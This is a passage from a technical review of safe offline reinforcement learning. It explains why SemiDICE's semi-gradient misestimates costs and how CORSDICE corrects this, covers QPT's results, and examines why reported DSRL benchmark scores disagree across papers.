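The first term now averages over all logged states instead of the starting states. Kim and colleagues show that this change also follows from the semi-gradient. If the logged data follow the logging policy's occupancy measure, then (1 − γ) · E_{p₀}[ν(s₀)] equals E_{μ_D}[ν(s) − γν(s′)], and ignoring the gradient of ν(s′) leaves only the ν(s) term.

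At the minimum, the slope in each ν(s) is zero, which requires

Σ_a π_β(a | s) · w(s, a) = 1 in every logged state.

This is the condition for w · π_β to be a policy, so w is the ratio π/π_β of action probabilities, which Kim and colleagues call a policy correction. This ratio describes how the new policy changes the choice of action in a state, but not how often the policy reaches that state.

The problem that SemiDICE approximately solves is

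maximize over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r − λc − α · D_f(sₜ) ) ],

where D_f(s) = Σ_a π_β(a | s) · f( π(a | s)/π_β(a | s) ) measures how far the policy's choices in state s are from those in the log. COptiDICE penalizes a change in the distribution of visits, while this objective penalizes a change in behavior along the policy's own path. The solution is only approximate because the regression target for Q uses ν(s′), leaving out a term that the exact value of the next state would include.

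Kim and colleagues state that the resulting weights violate the flow constraint, but the weights can satisfy it by chance. In a problem with a single state, such as the running example, the two kinds of ratio are identical, so the cost estimate would be correct.

This can go wrong with only two states. In one example, an agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay or leave. If it leaves, it moves to a second state, where it has only one action and incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9 and a logging policy that leaves the safe state with probability 1/9, each state makes up half of the log. The true cost is 0.9 for a policy that always leaves and 0 for one that always stays.

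The policy correction in the second state is 1 for every policy, because there is no choice to make there. The estimate E_{μ_D}[w·c] is therefore 0.5 whether the policy leaves or stays. As a result, λ falls to zero under a limit of 0.6 even if the policy always leaves, and it keeps rising under a limit of 0.2 even after the policy has learned to stay.

COptiDICE as published uses the full gradient, so this diagnosis does not apply to it. Kim and colleagues tested its predecessor OptiDICE, which also uses the full gradient, on randomly generated finite problems. Averaged over 300 runs, OptiDICE satisfied the flow constraint and SemiDICE did not. COptiDICE's violations on DSRL must have other causes, which may include the bias from using a single observed next state and the difficulty of training its networks.

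### Recovering the state frequencies

Kim and colleagues keep the semi-gradient partly because its weights average to one in each logged state, so they cannot all be zero, and the policy is defined in every logged state. They also keep it because the separate regression for Q averages over the observed next states before the convex function h is applied, which removes the bias from using a single next state.

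Their method, CORSDICE, adds a step that computes the missing state ratio w(s), the policy's share of time in s divided by the log's share. With the policy correction w(a | s) held fixed, it solves

maximize over w(s) ≥ 0: −E_{μ_D}[ f(w(s)) ]

subject to w(s) · μ_D(s) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s̄, ā) · w(s̄) · w(ā | s̄) · μ_D(s̄, ā),

where the sum runs over the previous states s̄ and actions ā. The constraints alone determine w(s). The objective is there to make the problem convex, so that one minimization over a function of the state can solve it.

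That minimization again has an average inside a convex function, this time over both actions and next states, but each logged row contains only one action and one next state. CORSDICE trains another network to predict the average, and the gradient is correct if the prediction is exact.

The full density ratio is then w(s) · w(a | s). In the two-state example with the policy that always leaves, the state ratios are 0.2 and 1.8, so the estimated cost is 0.5 · 1.8 = 0.9, the correct value. CORSDICE repeatedly improves the policy for the current λ, estimates the state ratios and updates λ. It updates λ using the cost estimate itself, while COptiDICE uses an upper bound on the cost.

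Kim and colleagues tested the estimator by predicting the discounted reward of SemiDICE policies on three D4RL tasks. The test used rewards, but the same formula applies to costs. The table gives the root mean square error.

| Task | Policy correction alone | With the state ratio | IHOPE | DualDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.62 | 20.70 | 78.61 | 58.08 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.58 | 26.44 | 57.92 | 162.81 |
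| Walker2d | 111.63 | 9.20 | 90.01 | 20.53 |

DualDICE is an older ratio method that has to evaluate actions that are not in the log. IHOPE also computes a state ratio from the policy correction, but it uses a less stable min-max search. The new estimator has the smallest error in all three tasks, between a third and a twelfth of the error from using the policy correction alone.

On DSRL, with five seeds, CORSDICE's average cost was below the limit in all 38 tasks. COptiDICE exceeded the limit in 25 tasks and BC-Safe in eight. CORSDICE's average reward was also higher than BC-Safe's, by 0.05 in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym and by 0.17 in MetaDrive.

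It was sometimes more conservative than safety required. In the swimming task it earned a reward of 0.09, while COptiDICE earned 0.56 and was also safe. It also differs from COptiDICE in several ways, including the training of ν, the extra regression for Q and the cost estimate, so the prediction test is stronger evidence for the correction itself than the DSRL scores are.

### The newest scores

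The Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) of Hu and colleagues (September 2026) builds on a sequence model that reads the most recent steps and two targets, the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed, and imitates the action that followed in the log. QPT adds a bonus for the learned reward of the predicted action and a penalty for its learned cost. At run time, it generates candidate actions from several pairs of targets, discards those whose learned cost exceeds the remaining allowance, and takes the one with the highest learned reward. Its cost critics use the smaller of two estimates in their training targets, an optimistic choice that CPQ avoids. QPT relies on imitation to keep its actions close to the data.

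An ablation on a running task shows that the two critics have opposing effects. Training with imitation and data augmentation gave a reward of 0.54 and a cost of 0.65. Adding only the reward bonus raised these to 0.85 and 0.99, while adding only the cost penalty lowered them to 0.15 and 0.22. With both terms and the selection among candidates, QPT reached a reward of 0.88 and a cost of 0.45.

Hu and colleagues report a single cost limit of 10 for all 38 tasks. QPT stayed within it in every task, while BC-Safe exceeded it in one, CPQ in 11, BCQ-Lagrangian in 23 and COptiDICE in 24. CPQ had no violations in BulletSafetyGym or MetaDrive, but its MetaDrive rewards were negative. QPT's average reward was nearly twice that of BC-Safe in MetaDrive (0.71 against 0.36), but only slightly higher in the other two groups. In the two tasks where a car presses buttons, QPT stayed within the limit, but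 its rewards were −0.15 and −0.33, so its policies there were of little use.

### Why the papers disagree

The same baseline can look very different from one paper to the next. The table gives average reward and then average cost.

| Method and task group | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE, SafetyGymnasium | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.34 / 6.45 |
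| COptiDICE, BulletSafetyGym | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.48 / 2.12 |
| COptiDICE, MetaDrive | 0.58 / 2.77 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 0.07 / 0.93 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian, SafetyGymnasium | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.56 / 3.15 | 0.40 / 6.70 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian, BulletSafetyGym | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.75 / 1.78 | 0.60 / 1.54 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian, MetaDrive | 0.54 / 2.05 | 1.33 / 2.43 | 0.29 / 0.64 |

In MetaDrive, COptiDICE appears to violate the cost limit in two papers and to earn almost no reward in the third. One reason for the difference may be how strict the limit is, since a stricter limit makes the same cost a larger violation but can also make the trained policy more cautious.

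Tuning is another reason. To find out what each algorithm could do at its best, Liu and colleagues chose settings by running policies in the simulator, and they tuned the safety-related ones at a cost limit of 40. For each task, Hu and colleagues report the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none did. A user who has only logged data could not choose settings in either of these ways.

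Selecting configurations by their test scores also makes the reported costs too low. A configuration whose true cost is slightly above the limit can pass by luck. Thirteen of QPT's 38 reported costs are between 0.90 and 0.99, and none is above 1. If these same scores were used for selection, some of those 13 policies would probably exceed the limit in a new set of episodes.

Some of the comparisons are also not independent. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes baseline results directly from the DSRL paper. The CPQ and COptiDICE scores in the PDCA comparison match those of Liu and colleagues to the second decimal in all five tasks, so they are probably from the same runs. Hu and colleagues say they ran the baselines themselves, but in the four button-pressing tasks their scores for CPQ, COptiDICE and BCQ-Lagrangian are identical to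 Liu and colleagues' averages over three limits. Those scores are therefore unlikely to be results at a limit of 10, although Hu and colleagues report them as such.

Averages can also hide violations, both across tasks and within one. In Hu and colleagues' results, COptiDICE's average cost across the nine MetaDrive tasks is 0.93, which looks safe, but two of the tasks have costs of 1.54 and 1.92. In one of Liu and colleagues' circling tasks, CPQ has an average cost of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 1.86. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that wide means some episodes went far over the limit.
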